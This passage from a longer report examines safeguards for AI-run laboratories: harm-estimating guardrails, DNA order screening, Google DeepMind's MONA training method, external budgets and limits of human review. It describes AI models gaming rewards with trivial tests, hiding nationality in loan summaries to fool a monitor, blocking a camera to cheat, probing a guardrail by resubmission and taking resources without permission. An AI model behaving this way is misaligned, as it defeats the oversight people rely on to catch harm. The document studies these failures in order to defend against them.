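The guardrail's own theories may also be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested several guardrails in 10,000 simulated runs of a task in which an agent repeatedly chose between options and could die. One guardrail, which "cheated" by using the true probability of harm, nearly eliminated deaths at low thresholds, but at a threshold of 10% the agent often died. This is to be expected, since 20 actions with a 10% risk each give an 88% chance of death. A guardrail that averaged over the possible theories also prevented deaths at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones.

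A third kind of guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Suppose a theory with 99% probability implies that an experiment is harmless, and a theory with 1% probability implies that it has a 1 in 200 chance of causing harm. The average risk is 1 in 20,000, so the averaging guardrail accepts the experiment. The pessimistic guardrail uses 1 in 200 and blocks it, provided the second theory still counts as plausible. In the simulations, the pessimistic guardrail tended to overestimate harm. It would therefore block some safe experiments, and might block the most original ones most often, because there would be little evidence to rule out pessimistic theories about them.

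An agent that can resubmit rejected experiments may find the guardrail's mistakes by trial and error. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals and the agent submits 100 independent variations, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Limiting resubmissions, or sending repeated rejections to a person, would reduce this risk. A predictor trained without using the guardrail's decisions has no incentive to search for these mistakes, but a generator that writes many proposals could still get a harmful one through by chance.

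### Checks on DNA, chemicals and models

Biologists who need a new piece of DNA usually order it from a company or make it on a benchtop machine. A check at that point can stop a dangerous experiment no matter who or what proposed it. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, describes this screening as "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, because companies that skip the checks can win orders others turn down.

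The United States has begun to make the checks compulsory. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will apply in full from October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

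The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from two biosecurity experts: Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is concerned about DNA pieces too short for the rule to cover, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule applies only to new machines and only within the United States, and that researchers can alter organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign companies will adopt screening so they can sell to American customers.

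The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want to keep it unclear which providers might let a dangerous order through. If the 90% refers only to providers that screen, about 28% of all providers could still miss one. Someone who knew which providers to use could avoid the high risk of being caught that comes with choosing blindly.

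Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps its function. The customer check may also offer little protection when an AI agent works inside a respectable laboratory, because the supplier already trusts the laboratory. The laboratory would need its own rule about who may place orders.

Chemical controls rely more on lists. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments restrict listed toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. But a robot can combine ordinary ingredients into a compound that isn't on any list, so a laboratory also has to check the planned reaction and its likely products.

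AI companies use safeguards such as training models to refuse dangerous biological requests and running separate programs to block harmful answers. They set different thresholds for when a model could contribute too much to misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common measure, expected harm, which accounts for both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of an epidemic would count for much more than the same chance of a spill. Analysts would estimate the harm in a set of scenarios without AI, then estimate how much AI would add.

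These safeguards are easier to maintain on a company's own servers than on a model that anyone can download and modify. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons could "meaningfully erode". The companies' support for a check at the DNA supplier suggests that they don't expect model safeguards to be enough.

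### Rewarding approved steps instead of results

Guardrails and order checks stop proposals after a system has made them. Developers can also change what the system learns to propose. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's method for doing this, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, on three simple tasks.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to do something useless or harmful now because it makes a high score easier later. Under MONA, the training considers only the present step:

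score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to help with the rest of the task, without waiting to see whether it does. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Suppose an agent can either calibrate an instrument or tamper with it before an experiment. The overseer gives calibration 0.5 points and tampering none. The experiment then earns 1 point with a calibrated instrument and 2 with a tampered one, because the readings look better. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the points from both steps, so it favours tampering by 2 points to 1.5. MONA scores the first step separately, so it favours calibration by 0.5 points to 0. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the tampering as cheating, as long as they see no good reason for it.

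In the first of the three tasks, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned points when the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned fewer points, but its programs did better on proper tests it hadn't seen.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English applicant with the same finances sceptically. A second language model checked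 the summaries for references to nationality, but the average penalty it gave was below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third task was a small grid in which an agent pushed a box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could block the camera and push in a second box for extra points. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results from the original project's published data for a version that used a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

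Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training. Longer runs are needed to show whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

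The protection depends on approving proposals without using their results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, and the model again learned to hide nationality. A laboratory using MONA would therefore have a chemist judge a proposed reaction before seeing its yield. Letting the yield influence the reward would bring back part of the original problem.

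MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers. It could also mislead the overseer within a single proposal. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do serious damage. In a laboratory, a complete protocol may be too large a step, but an overseer can't learn much about an experiment's purpose from a single transfer of liquid.

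MONA would probably also lead to fewer discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA would discourage surprising experiments in the same way, including the "alien science" that Molecule.one's founder hopes for. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because they considered the risks still limited and monitoring good enough. That was before the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into another company's systems.

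### Budgets set outside the system

A budget that the system can't change limits the damage even if both the guardrail and the training fail. If a separate computer had enforced the time limit on Sakana's AI Scientist, the system would have gained no extra time by editing the code.

Budgets for different resources leave different gaps.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
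| Computing time | Experiments that run on indefinitely | Other uses of the assigned processors, such as ROME's mining |
| Money | Buying extra equipment or computing | Services the meter doesn't count, such as Opus 5's free model calls |
| Stocks of reagents | Running more or larger experiments than people planned | Harm from a small amount |
| Accounts and network access | Reaching other organisations' computers or placing orders | Weaknesses in the barrier, or people who pass on access |

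The limits also need to apply to a group of agents as a whole. A cap of $100 per agent would have let the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident spend about $120,000 in total.

A cap on the number of experiments strengthens the harm threshold by limiting the total risk. If the laboratory allows at most 10,000 experiments a year, each with at most a 1 in a million chance of harm, the total risk is at most 1% a year. The cap is easy to enforce because a robot can count experiments reliably, but the 1% figure still depends on the guardrail's estimates of each experiment's risk.

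A budget doesn't remove an agent's incentive to get more resources. The knowledge-seeking agent with a one-year horizon, for example, would still have a strong incentive to get around a cap of one instrument. Handling legitimate requests faster may help a little. If asking for an instrument took no longer than taking one without permission, the agent would gain nothing by taking it unless people would refuse the request.

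Laboratories can also restrict an agent to a range of safe actions. Farquhar and colleagues mention an agent that manages a data centre and can choose freely within set limits. They consider this approach sensible but think it works best where people already know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach an outcome. A search over temperatures for a familiar reaction meets those conditions much better than an open-ended search for new chemistry.

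### How much human reviewers can catch

All these limits rely on people, who set the thresholds, decide on requests and judge the cases that the guardrail holds. There is little direct evidence on how often experts recognise a dangerous experiment before anyone runs it, and the evidence on merely bad proposals is not encouraging. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study could hardly predict which ideas would work, and the chemists who adjusted Gemini and Maria's first plan missed the two incompatible ingredients. Deliberate or learned concealment would probably be even harder to spot, since each of the loan summaries looked reasonable by itself.

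The number of proposals makes this worse. At ten minutes each, reviewing 12,000 reactions a week would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working full time. Suppose one reaction in 10,000 is dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones but also flag 2% of the safe ones. In an average week they would flag about 241 reactions, only one of them dangerous. After months of false alarms, reviewers might well start approving flagged reactions without much thought.

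If two reviewers each missed 10% of cases and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1%. Reviewers with the same training often overlook the same things, so the real improvement from adding a second reviewer would probably be smaller. Checking a random sample works for common problems but not rare ones. If 20 experiments share a fault, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one experiment is dangerous, the chance of including it is 5%.

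Approving a whole plan in advance, as people did for the Suzuki–Miyaura robot, is usually more practical than approving each experiment separately. The plan can list the permitted ingredients, amounts and temperatures. The 384 experiments on the first plate differed mainly in their starting compounds, so a chemist could have reviewed the common conditions once and then looked for unusual combinations. This lets reviewers spend most of their time on the new parts of the plan, but a single mistake in the approved plan can affect every experiment.

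According to 王, Esvelt thinks the new DNA policy will create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University says the federal standards agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

### Rules for autonomous laboratories

No country seems to have written rules specifically for autonomous laboratories. These laboratories have to follow the same rules as others, and some recent American rules affect them in particular.

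A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes making a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the rules no longer depend mainly on a list of pathogens. Institutions that receive federal funding for life sciences must assess all their proposed and ongoing research in that field, and borderline projects need an independent review. If a language model writes hundreds of proposals, an institution will have to decide when one counts as proposed research.

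The US government's policy on dangerous gain-of-function research generally does not cover purely computational work, according to Wain-Hobson in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. It applies once the work results in a biological agent that meets the policy's definition. In an ordinary laboratory, weeks may pass between a design and the experiment, giving people time to notice a problem. An automated laboratory could shorten that gap to minutes. The White House plans to set up a group of federal agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, including computational research.

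The November policy on DNA comes closest to a rule for laboratory robots. A new benchtop synthesiser may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, and it may work offline only under set conditions. The check is in the equipment, so it applies equally to jobs from a student, a predictor or an agent. Extending it to chemistry robots would be harder, because someone would first have to specify which reactions to prohibit, and the hazards of a new reaction may be unknown until someone has tried it.
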